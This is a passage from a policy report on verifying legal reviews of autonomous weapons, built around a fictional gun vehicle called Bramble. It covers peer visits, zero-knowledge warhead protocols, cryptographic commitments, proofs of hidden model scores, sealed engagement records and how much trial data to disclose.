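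| A general's letter asking for approval by Friday | Put the letter on file and finish the tests anyway |

The reviewers could ask for extra trials, and the visitors would make up the results. It would be a good sign if the reviewers asked a lot of questions. If they approved the vehicle on the first afternoon, the visitors could probably conclude, even without interviews, that the review wasn't rigorous.

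### What the visit could prove

Visitors would mainly assess whether the reviewers are competent and what legal standard they apply. They would learn far more about that standard by watching the reviewers weigh an error rate than by reading a list of the treaties they consult.

Some invented figures illustrate how much this could help. Suppose that a strict authority notices each of the five planted faults with a probability of 0.9, and a rubber stamp with a probability of 0.4. The strict authority will find at least four of them about 92 per cent of the time, and the rubber stamp about 9 per cent. If an outsider first thought the authority equally likely to be either, seeing it find at least four should make them 91 per cent sure that it is strict. With the approval rates used earlier, an approval from this authority would then raise the outsider's confidence in a weapon from 50 to about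 85 per cent, whereas a convincing published procedure raised it to only 71 per cent.

However, reviewers may behave differently on a real programme. Nobody has spent ten years and a billion pounds on the invented vehicle, and no general's career depends on it. A lawyer who would give way to a general on a real programme can safely stand up to a fictional one. If half of all rubber-stamp authorities can act like strict ones during a visit, the same good result should leave the outsider only 65 per cent sure that the authority is strict. An approval would then raise confidence in a weapon to about 70 per cent, which is no better than if the outsider had only read the procedure.

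The closed files matter because they can contain evidence that an authority can't easily stage for visitors, such as a request for more tests dated two years before the weapon entered service. Interviews help too, because a procurement manager may recall a delay that the lawyers forgot, or have no memory of one they boasted about.

Neither would reveal a weapon that never reached the reviewers. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an inspection system designed around sites that states had declared repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Visitors to a reviewing authority would see an orderly list of reviews but no sign of targeting software that nobody had submitted.

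The visit also could not show whether troops obey the conditions of use, and its result would go out of date. British reviewers serve three-year tours, so visitors who came every four years might never meet the same reviewer twice.

### Who should visit whom

Close allies would be the easiest visitors to admit. They already share secrets, so the host could redact less of the closed files. An ally whose soldiers may have to operate near Bramble also has a good reason to be strict. But outsiders will suspect that allies go easy on one another, especially if they take turns as host, so the visitors' report would be more convincing if it criticised something.

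Neutral states would look more impartial. Switzerland, for example, reviews its own weapons and could supply qualified people. But few neutral states could do the same, because few countries are known to conduct reviews at all. A neutral visitor may also lack the clearance to read much of a real file, and would depend more on the invented case.

A favourable report from a rival would be the most persuasive, so a rival might never write one. The rival could also use the visit to gather intelligence. Even the invented case would give it clues, because a reviewer who insists on locking Bramble's gun at night may have required the same for a real vehicle. The host could reduce that risk by asking for a case unlike anything it owns. It would probably still refuse to let a rival choose from its closed files.

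The best compromise seems to be a team of neutral members with an observer from a rival state. The chemical weapons rules keep the accuser's nationals off the inspection team but allow the accuser an observer, who can make recommendations and must be kept informed. In a peer visit, a rival's observer could have the same role and see the procedures and the invented case, while the neutral members read the files. There is some precedent for this, since Chinese and American experts have served together on biological peer reviews in France and Morocco, though disease laboratories are easier to review than weapons.

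Starting with allies would make sense. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A few visits between allies would show whether the method works and how many secrets it reveals. The danger is that the allies would be content with these visits and not extend them to other states.

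### Why a buyer must still do its own review

Even if visits went well, a government could not accept another state's approval of a weapon as it accepts a certificate for a firewall. Article 36 requires the state acquiring a weapon to determine whether its own use of that weapon would be lawful, and the answer can differ between states. For example, a seller outside the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines could honestly approve a mine that a buyer inside the treaty is forbidden to possess.

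Circumstances can also differ, even where the law is the same. Suppose Bramble's maker sells it to a country where farmers carry rifles to protect their animals. The seller's trials used unarmed role-players dressed as its own civilians, so the figure of two mistakes in 1,000 is a poor guide to how often Bramble would shoot a farmer. The buyer might also have fewer operators to watch the live picture. A competent review by the seller would have had no reason to consider either problem.

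A peer visit can help the buyer judge how far to rely on the seller's evidence. If the visitors found the seller's reviewers careful, the buyer could accept their work on the gun and the ammunition and spend its own money on trials with armed farmers. It would need the seller's trial data to know where to begin, so the contract should require the seller to hand that over.

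## Proving a test result without showing the system

A state may share its trial data with a customer but will not share them with a rival. Physicists and cryptographers have found ways to prove one fact about a secret object, such as a test result, without revealing the object. They first worked on this problem for nuclear warheads. If a treaty requires states to dismantle warheads, inspectors must be able to tell a real one from a dummy, but no state will let foreigners see how its warheads work. Showing the design to a country without nuclear weapons would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

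### A box with two lights

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only a yes or no. Britain and Norway started developing one together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a detector that picks up gamma rays from a sealed container, and an electronic unit that compares their energies with those of the material the host has declared. The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is missing or there is too little of it. It then deletes its data.

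The host must be sure that this box doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication" in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The two checks conflict because the box will probably stay with the host before the inspection, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it.

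Britain and Norway tried to solve this by designing the box together and building it from cheap standard parts. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any part for a spare, then take the removed part away to examine it. After a measurement, the inspector can examine everything except the part that processed the secret data.

The first field test, in June 2009, used radioactive cobalt in a mock bomb. By 2012 the partners were measuring real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, where the box checked whether the ratio of two isotopes was above an agreed threshold without showing the ratio. But in 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom (*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015) still called it a research tool. They had written its software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code much closer to machine code, to find out which was easier to check. By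 then the two friendly governments had spent eight years learning how to trust a box that compares one ratio with one number. A box that checked the results of trials of Bramble, the hypothetical gun vehicle, would contain far more software for inspectors to examine.

### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Another weakness of a threshold is that the host knows where it lies, and therefore exactly which cheats will pass. Glaser and his colleagues preferred to compare each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. Their 2014 *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, describes a way to do this using a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

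Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, N, without telling him what N is. She brings two buckets and says that each holds 100 − N marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, and then counts. If both buckets hold 100, Bob has seen only a number he knew beforehand. If the cups instead hold 30 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets with 70 and 60, but Bob will count 90 and 110 if he pairs the 30 with the 60 and the 40 with the 70.

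The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel, and some of the neutrons passing through them leave bubbles that stay in place to be counted later.

1. Host and inspector agree on the count that every detector should show at the end, say 1,200. This is what the neutron beam would produce with nothing in its way.
2. The host privately preloads sets of detectors with a "negative" of the template. Where the template would let through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, the host puts in 700 beforehand. Where it would let through enough for 900, the host puts in 300.
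3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead under test.
4. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and the new bubbles add to the old ones.
5. The two sides count. If the objects match, every detector reads about 1,200, give or take the random scatter of about 35 (the square root of 1,200).

A host with a fake warhead can preload one set of detectors to suit the fake. This works only if the inspector puts that set behind the fake, which has a probability of 1/2. With fresh detectors and a fresh choice each round, the host's chance of passing ten rounds would be (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 per cent.

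Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the physics at Princeton with small cubes of aluminium and steel under a black hood (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*). They used seven detectors, one beam energy and one viewing angle, and added up ten exposures to reach an expected count of 1,191 per detector.

| Object under the hood | How often a matching object would look at least this different |
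|---|---|
| Same pattern as the template | 47% of the time |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than once in a million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than once in a million billion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than once in a million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% of the time |

The method confirmed the matching object and clearly exposed three of the four fakes. The result for the fourth was weaker, and Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. They also calculate that if a host presents ten objects, of which only the template is real, and a mismatched detector set escapes notice 10 per cent of the time, the host passes one round with a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19.

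This experiment did not use a warhead. Princeton University (2016) listed the unresolved questions, including how to obtain and confirm the template, how to look after the preloaded detectors, and how to fire neutrons safely at a real weapon. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) describes another method that protects the measurement without electronics or software.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the test shows only that the objects are alike. If every object the host declared were an empty container, they would all match. Inspectors therefore need some other reason to trust the template, such as having picked it themselves from a missile in service.

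*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) also considers honest mistakes. If the object is slightly out of line, or the beam runs for too short a time, the counts are no longer flat and part of the secret negative shows. The paper suggests photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host could then check in private that the detectors show nothing secret before releasing them, and the inspector could use the photographs to confirm that the host had changed nothing.

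The third criticism matters most for weapons reviews. In the cryptographers' original version, Bob can't convince anyone else of what he learned, because he and Alice could have made up the record of their exchange. Marleau and colleagues note that arms control needs a proof that can convince others, since other states also want to know that the test was real. A parliament that hears about a test from a minister wants to know this too.

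### Sealing the test plan before the test

Software is easier to seal than a warhead because a ministry can use a cryptographic commitment, a short published code that fixes the content of a secret file. The ministry produces the code by running the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a code of, say, 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code. With a sound hash function, nobody can work back from the code to the file or find a second file that gives the same code.

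Before Bramble's trials, the ministry could put version 2 of the software, the test plan and the pass mark in one file. It would run the file through a formula that produces a code, then publish the code with the date. Years later, after a shooting, a court or a cleared committee could demand the file and run it through the same formula. If the codes matched, the court would know that this was the plan the ministry had before it saw any results. If they didn't, the file had been changed.

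Sealing the test plan before the trial would stop an official from raising the permitted error rate after the system performed badly in the rain. It would also expose selective reporting. If each set of 60 night runs had a one-in-twenty chance of being perfect by luck, a ministry that secretly ran 14 sets would have a better than even chance of getting at least one perfect set (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51), and could put only that set in the file. If the sealed plan allowed for only one set, the court could ask about the other 13.

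The ministry could still cheat by publishing codes for several plans and opening only the one that suits it. The codes therefore need serial numbers, with one plan for each version of the software, and the ministry should have to account for every number. It could also rehearse the test in secret before sealing anything. It can also refuse to open the file or claim to have lost it, though everyone would still know the file had existed.

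A short document needs extra protection because an enemy can guess its contents. Suppose the review ends in a standard form with two blanks, one for an error rate from 0.0 to 10.0 per cent and one for any of 20 speed limits. That makes 101 × 20 = 2,020 possible forms. An enemy with a blank copy could compute the code for every possible form in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the ministry adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret until it reveals the document. A salt of 256 random bits gives each form 2^256 possible versions, far too many to try.

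The ministry can use a hash tree to open one record and keep the rest closed. Bramble's three main trials had 1,560 runs. The ministry gives each run's record its own salt and computes its code. It then hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single code remains, which it publishes. To open run 812, it hands over that record, its salt, and the 11 neighbouring codes needed to get from the record to the top (a tree with 11 levels has room for 2,048 records). The committee repeats the 11 steps and checks that the result matches the published code. Each record needs its own salt because some of the neighbouring codes belong to other runs, and a record that says only "target" or "not a target" would otherwise be easy to guess from its code.

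The calculation takes almost no time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to every intermediate result of one language model run, and 0.007 milliseconds to prepare the opening of a single item. A committee could therefore ask for a random sample of records. If the ministry had invented 5 per cent of its 1,560 records, a committee that opened 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one invented record (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The committee would still have to recognise that the record was false, which is much easier if the record includes the camera footage.

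### Proving the score of a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people who never see the document, whereas a commitment eventually requires somebody to see it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score on public test data.

The state commits to the weights. It then runs the model on the test images, records every step of the arithmetic, and turns this record into polynomials. If every step was correct, the polynomials satisfy a set of equations at every point. The verifier checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks from about 2 × 10^37 points and the degree is a million, a false record has less than one chance in 10^31 of passing. Other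 random numbers mask the values the verifier sees, so those values reveal nothing about the weights.

The state can also derive the "random" points from a hash of the proof, whose output it can't control. It then doesn't need a live verifier and can publish the proof as a file, which a parliament, an ally and a rival can each check on their own computers. This removes the difficulty with third parties that Marleau and colleagues found in the warhead protocol.

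If the test data are public, the developer can train the model on them. The warhead protocol suggests a solution, because it relies on the inspector choosing after the host has prepared. The state would first commit to the weights of version 2, and a neutral body would then pick the test scenes, so the developer could not tune the model to them.

Such proofs now take much less time. In 2015, Marleau and colleagues wrote that proving knowledge of a file with a given hash could take hours or days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the main part of proving one step of a modern hash function at 2.8 millionths of a second. It also describes a system that proves the output of large language models on a single graphics processor, and summarises FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured a range of smaller models. The table also includes zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable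 AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* used for comparison. A token is a word or part of one.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 to 13 billion | 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, after a slower commitment to the weights | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens (6.4 cents) | No |
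| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token text, in batches of 24 | Yes |

These figures measure different work. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the text, whereas Sable proves a whole reply. But Sable would be a poor choice for a weapon. Solberg calculates that it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, and a large test might need more. Speed also depends on hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times of 104 to 526 seconds on an ordinary 32-thread processor for three versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of text.

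Bramble processes images, and the software that finds people in them is usually far smaller than these language models. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proofs for every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices, including image models, using a server with 4 terabytes of memory. *NanoZK* (2026) found that the slowest part of a language model to prove is often "attention", the step that relates each word to the others. Software without that step should take less computation to prove.

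A rough estimate for Bramble shows that the computing time is not a serious obstacle for a weapon that takes years to develop. If each of the 1,560 runs has 100 camera frames and each frame takes a minute to prove, the total is 156,000 minutes, or about 108 days on one machine and just over a day on a hundred.

The proof may also concern a slightly different model from the original. Most AI software uses rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary from one chip to another. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, so engineers convert the model first. In Solberg's main test, the converted model and the original had the same top choice for the next token 86.3 per cent of the time. ZKTorch reports no loss of accuracy on its benchmark, so the gap can be small. Still, if the ministry proves the score of a converted Bramble, it must also install the converted version in the vehicle.

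A zero-knowledge proof also reveals the answer, even though it hides the weights, and an answer such as Bramble's error rate in heavy rain may itself be secret. Giving only yes-or-no answers doesn't solve this if outsiders can ask as many questions as they like. Each well-chosen question halves the range of possible error rates, so seven questions narrow it to less than one percentage point (2^7 = 128). The state therefore has to decide which results it can safely publish before it proves any of them.

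### Testing inside a sealed machine

Secure hardware offers a kind of proof that takes less computation. The state loads the model and the test scenes into a chip that keeps its memory encrypted while it works. The chip runs the test and signs a statement of which software it ran and the score. The model runs as ordinary software, so nobody has to convert it or wait a long time for a proof.

This is another information barrier, and both sides must again trust it. The ministry must believe that the chip's maker can't read the model, and the outsider must believe that the ministry can't forge the signature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list security features built into AI chips as one of six ways to check that states follow rules on large AI systems. They warn of unsolved technical problems and of suppliers whom one side may not trust. noze's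 *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection for the H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A defence ministry with the chip in its own building is well placed to attempt such an attack.

Baker and colleagues also propose small groups of computers that both sides can physically guard. They would use these to oversee thousands of chips over several months. Testing a vehicle's software would be a much smaller job, and a few machines in a locked room with no outside connection might be enough. Each side could bring spare parts for the other to inspect, as Britain and Norway planned, and the two sides could destroy the machines afterwards. A rival might accept this sooner than a chip designed in the other side's country, though it would still have to agree to the test scenes.

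### A sealed record of every shot

Commitments can also help after a weapon enters service, when outsiders want to know whether soldiers keep to the conditions of use. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed sealed records for a different purpose, to help enforce a treaty that would ban weapons that choose their own targets but allow remotely controlled ones. The same vehicle can be either, depending on its software. The two physicists thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that software had no autonomous mode, so they proposed using the records to check afterwards that a human had ordered each attack.

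For every engagement, the state would keep a record of what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. A "glass box", so called because its design would be public, would store the time and a hash of this record. A second glass box on the vehicle would detect the shot, store its time and a hash of the vehicle's data, and receive the code from the operator's console. If the console's recorded time was later than the shot's, the operator couldn't have ordered it.

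Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the codes on regular visits. Anyone who stole the codes would have only "strings of gibberish". If an engagement raised suspicion, the organisation would ask the state for the record of that engagement and compare it with the code.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that the organisation could pick engagements at random as well as on suspicion, for example when a vehicle reacted faster than a human could. It would wait until the record no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. A vehicle that destroys itself in the attack would first send its data to the control station. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record such attacks, but says engineers still need to build and test the system and study how states might cheat. Even without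 a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes.

Bramble fires without waiting for an order, so it would fail the test that Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for. But the record could also contain the vehicle's speed, the light level, the distance to the nearest house, the software version and whether an operator was watching. A cleared committee could then check whether Bramble met the conditions the reviewer set. If Bramble fired in 200 engagements and broke its conditions in 20 of them, a committee that opened 20 records at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Published procedures provide almost no evidence of whether weapons meet such conditions in use, so even a voluntary scheme would be a real improvement.

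The seal proves that nobody has changed a record since the glass box hashed it, but the record could have been false from the start. A faulty or tampered-with speed sensor, for example, would produce a false record with a valid seal. A state could also refuse to open an embarrassing record, but the treaty organisation or intermediary would already have the record's hash code and could report the refusal.

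### Lawful conduct has no template

These methods prove that somebody did a particular calculation on certain inputs, or that a file has not changed. Suppose the ministry proves beyond doubt that version 2 marked only 2 of 1,000 role-players as targets in daylight. An outsider still doesn't know whether real villagers look and move like the role-players. If nobody thought to include farmers with rifles, the proof is still valid, but Bramble may shoot them. A sealed test plan at least lets a court see later what the testers left out.

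The ministry could also prove the score of version 2 and send version 3 to the troops. In principle, a hash of the software in the vehicle would show the difference. But somebody would have to read the installed software directly, because a rigged vehicle could report the expected hash while running something else. Altmann also points out that an army can load a different version soon after the inspectors leave. Unannounced checks by a cleared reviewer and a trustworthy record of the software version used for every shot would make such a swap riskier.

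A proof also cannot show that the pass mark was right. A ministry could prove that Bramble makes fewer than 5 mistakes in 1,000, but not that this error rate is lawful near a particular village. Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI rules in general, noting that even if states could verify perfectly that a model had scored below some limit, they would need a separate analysis to learn whether the limit served its purpose.

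Warhead inspectors avoid much of this difficulty because they have a template. Once both sides accept one warhead as genuine, inspectors only need to check whether the next one matches it. Part of Bramble's review works the same way, since every vehicle in the field should carry an exact copy of the approved software. But there is no such template for lawful conduct. Two scenes can look identical to a camera but differ in law, because the man with a rifle is a soldier in one and a herder guarding his goats in the other. An attack that would kill a given number of bystanders may be lawful against a headquarters but unlawful against a single truck.

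The nearest substitute would be a large set of recorded scenes that lawyers had marked as "may attack" or "may not attack". A state could prove, without showing the scenes or the software, that Bramble agreed with the lawyers 998 times in 1,000, but outsiders would have to decide whether to trust the lawyers.

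## What evaluators can disclose, item by item

Cryptographic methods can prove that a published figure is genuine, but the state still has to choose which figures to publish. The choice for each item in a review file depends on how much it supports one of the five claims behind a rigorous review and on what an adversary would gain from it.

An item is good evidence only if a careless authority would find it hard to produce. Any ministry can write that its trials were thorough, but one that never staged a surrender will struggle to invent 200 convincing records of staged surrenders. An enemy can also learn a lot by watching a weapon, reading the maker's brochure or capturing a vehicle, so only what an item adds to that knowledge should count as the enemy's gain. The table shows how the items in the file on Bramble, the fictional gun vehicle, rate on both points.

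| Item | Support for a claim | What an adversary gains | Best way to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a review happened, and when | Strong, for a review before fielding | Almost nothing once the weapon is public | Publish, with the software version |
| The authority's qualifications and powers | Moderate, for competence and freedom to refuse | Nothing | Publish |
| The legal test | Strong, for the right standard | Very little | Publish, with an example |
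| Yearly counts of approvals, conditions and refusals | Moderate, for freedom to refuse | Little, if the numbers are large enough | Publish several years together |
| Number and type of trials | Moderate, for adequate evidence | Little from a total, more from a breakdown | Publish the total |
| Error rates | Strong, for adequate evidence | The best time and place to attack | Publish a ceiling |
| Conditions of use | Strong, for limits that bind the forces | When and where the weapon is useless | Publish those that reveal no weakness |
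| Known weaknesses | Strong, for adequate evidence | A plan of attack | Cleared reviewer now, public later |
| Training data and model details | Moderate, for adequate evidence | Disguises that work, perhaps an intelligence source | Cleared reviewer, with a short public summary |
| Dissent within the review | Strong, for freedom to refuse | Depends on what the dissent was about | Publish a count |

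### Dates, powers and counts

The first three rows roughly match the openness about process that Goussac and Liivoja recommend. A ministry could announce its secret legal reviews without publishing them, which has good precedent. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, has disclosed that it issued a classified report on an upgrade to the F-22A fighter in February 2025 and a classified update on the F-15EX in March 2025.

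The ministry should give the date of the last review before troops received the weapon. The UK government describes reviews at three points: when the ministry commits money to a capability, when it commits to a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. In an emergency, the first advice may be oral, with a full written version to follow. A ministry that published only the earliest date could truthfully claim a review before fielding even if the lawyer had seen no trial results. If the weapon's existence is secret, the notice has to wait until the government announces the weapon.

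Yearly counts of reviews and refusals can reveal too much in a small state. If the state reviews three weapons in a year, reports one refusal and then fields two of them, outsiders can tell which one the lawyers refused, and an enemy may guess why. Publishing five-year totals instead largely prevents this.

Dissent is harder to disclose. A record that an engineer called 60 night trials too few, and got a written answer, suggests that people in the ministry can speak freely. But the objection also points to a weakness, and engineers may keep quiet if they expect their memos to become public. The ministry could instead publish how many written objections it received over several years and how many led to more tests, and let a reviewer with security clearance read the objections. Even a count could backfire if ministers found a high number embarrassing and staff stopped putting their objections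 in writing.

### What a clean record proves

Outsiders may hear that a weapon passed its trials without a failure. Suppose Bramble recognises a surrender in every one of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that the trials cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

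(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For a large number of trials the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Cutting the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. The limits hold only under the tested conditions, so 3,000 daylight trials without a failure don't show how the weapon performs at night.

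Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age. If only 60 of Bramble's 3,000 trials took place in fog, the limit for fog is 4.9 per cent, whatever the limit for all 3,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For example, a trial team that recorded only shots fired would miss every civilian whom Bramble marked as a target before the operator stopped it.

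The trials must also be independent. Filming 30 actors and counting 100 video frames of each gives the team 3,000 results. But if Bramble nearly always gives the same answer for every frame of one actor, those results are worth only about 30 trials, and the limit is nearly 10 per cent.

For the same reason, evaluators should publish the number of trials with any error rate. Version 2 of Bramble's software missed 1 surrender in 200, or 0.5 per cent, but its true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent. In daylight it marked 2 civilians in 1,000 as targets. A vehicle that averaged 5 such mistakes per 1,000 would still make 2 or fewer in about one test in eight, so the ministry could promise with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 10 in 1,000, but not that it was below 5.

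An enemy gains little from knowing the total number of trials. FlightGlobal, summarising DOT&E's report on tests in 2025, noted that only one of that year's three tests of a new Navy anti-radar missile succeeded. Three tests are too few to give a useful estimate of the missile's reliability, since any success rate from about 1 to 90 per cent would fit the result. But readers could see that the testers admit failures. DOT&E's entry on the missile, *AARGM-ER*, also disclosed that the Navy planned to declare it ready for initial use before the formal operational tests were due to start. This disclosure is awkward for the Navy but would not help a radar crew survive an attack.

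The ministry should report physical and simulated trials separately. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible", and calls for testers to keep checking their simulations against physical results. Even a million simulated surrenders are weak evidence if the simulated soldiers drop their rifles more neatly than real soldiers do.

### One per cent on average, nine per cent in fog

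Averages over different conditions can be badly misleading. In a further hypothetical set of 1,000 trials, role-players dressed as civilians walk in front of Bramble.

| Weather | Trials | Marked as targets | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fog | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

A ministry could publish only the bottom row and still be truthful. But in fog, Bramble would pose nine times the published risk to a villager, and about 80 times the risk it poses in clear weather.

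Even the average is right only where there is fog 10 per cent of the time. At a valley base with fog 40 per cent of the time, the same two error rates would give an average of about 3.7 per cent (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 9). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which calculates how many randomly chosen test cases a tester needs, warns that existing test cases often do not follow the pattern of real use.

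Outsiders therefore need the fog figure more than any other. Without it, they cannot judge whether Bramble could be lawful in fog or whether the reviewer did anything about the problem. But an enemy would exploit the figure by waiting for fog. No wording removes this conflict, but a ministry can release part of what the figure shows.

### Bands and ceilings

A ministry could publish bands, such as "under 1 per cent" or "5 to 20 per cent", in place of exact figures. This does not help with fog, since an enemy who reads a band of 5 to 20 per cent for fog can still time its operations to the weather. Bands work better when only the exact figure needs to be secret, as with the range of a sensor. Public wording is often vaguer than a band, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check. FlightGlobal quotes DOT&E's description of an infrared sensor for Navy fighters, which detects targets at "tactically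 relevant ranges" but has "some problems". The ministry should also fix the edges of its bands before the trials, or it may be tempted to draw one just above its result.

The ministry can do better by stating a ceiling on the failure rate in the worst condition, without naming the condition. In the fog example, the ceiling would have to be about 15 per cent, because a true rate that high could still produce 9 failures in 100 trials. That number would alarm people without informing them much, since they could not tell whether Bramble ever fires in that condition.

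A ceiling on the error rate is more useful if it covers only the conditions in which the weapon may fire. If the gun stays locked in fog, the ministry can state that Bramble marks fewer than 1 in 100 civilians as targets in the conditions where it may fire. This addresses the danger to civilians, and an enemy learns only that Bramble has limits, as every weapon does.

Setting a failure-rate ceiling that holds in every permitted condition takes a lot of testing. Suppose there are ten conditions, each with its own ceiling set at 95 per cent confidence. The chance that at least one ceiling is wrong can be as high as 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). To be 95 per cent sure of all ten, the testers need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each. A 1 per cent ceiling then takes about 530 failure-free trials in each condition, rather than 300. A ministry with only 60 failure-free trials in each could not claim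 a ceiling below about 8.5 per cent.

Outsiders would still have to trust that the gun locks in fog. A cleared reviewer can check the lock and the separate error rates, then publish a sentence on whether the ceiling is correct. The reviewer should keep the fog figure secret for as long as an enemy could use it.

### Publishing later

Once every vehicle has software that copes with fog, an enemy can no longer use the old error rate to decide when to attack. If the state then published that rate, outsiders would learn that the testers had found a serious fault and that somebody had fixed it.

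Not every weakness goes away like this. Retraining may fix software that mistakes a walking stick for a rifle, but no update will let an ordinary camera see through thick fog. An ally that bought Bramble may also be slow to install the new version.

A promise to publish after repair is weak on its own, because the ministry decides when a flaw counts as repaired and could keep an unrepaired one secret indefinitely. The ministry should also set a date, perhaps five years after the approval, when it will publish the results whether or not the flaw has been repaired. It should need the cleared reviewer's agreement to delay publication beyond that date.

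The F-35 fighter shows the problem with leaving the release date open. The Pentagon classified the most comprehensive evaluation yet of the aircraft. According to Capaccio, in *F-35's capstone test report is stamped classified by Pentagon*, the test office would add only that the department "may decide to release an unclassified summary at a future date". Another test-office report listed serious shortcomings in the aircraft, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production a month later, according to Defense Daily. The public could read a redacted copy only because a watchdog group, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), obtained one under the Freedom of Information Act, after the Pentagon had already made the decision that the report should have informed.

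### Conditions of use, and how to surrender

Some conditions of use reveal no weakness because they come straight from the law. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon that a reviewer would allow against buildings and vehicles with nobody present but not against people, since burning them would cause unnecessary suffering. If the state published that condition, an enemy would learn only that the state meant to obey the law. Bramble's limits on use in rain and darkness should stay secret because they come from its flaws. Buchan also quotes standard wording from Australia's guide to reviews, under which a weapon can be "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". A state could publish such a finding, list the harmless conditions and give the number of secret ones.

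The ministry should publish only part of Bramble's rules on supervision. It should disclose that an operator must watch the live picture and be able to stop the gun, because many outsiders care most about human control. It should not disclose that the gun locks itself when the radio link drops, since an enemy who knew this could disarm the vehicle from a distance with a jammer.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the rule that keeps Bramble a kilometre from inhabited buildings. Publishing it would help villagers know where they are safe, but it would also encourage attackers to approach through the village, putting the same people in danger. That is a good reason to delay publication. After a few months, though, enemy scouts will have worked out the distance by noting where the vehicles stop, and secrecy will no longer protect anyone.

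The ministry should publish instructions for surrendering to Bramble, though this is an even harder decision than the previous items. A soldier can surrender safely only by making a signal that the software recognises, so without the instructions, someone trying to surrender in good faith might be killed. Attackers who knew the signal could fake a surrender to get close, but the same trick works on human sentries, and Additional Protocol I already forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender.

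### Training data, and failures nobody has seen

Few outsiders could learn much from Bramble's training images or the model itself, but an enemy with a copy of the model could test thousands of disguises on a computer. A summary of the data is more useful to outsiders and less dangerous to release.

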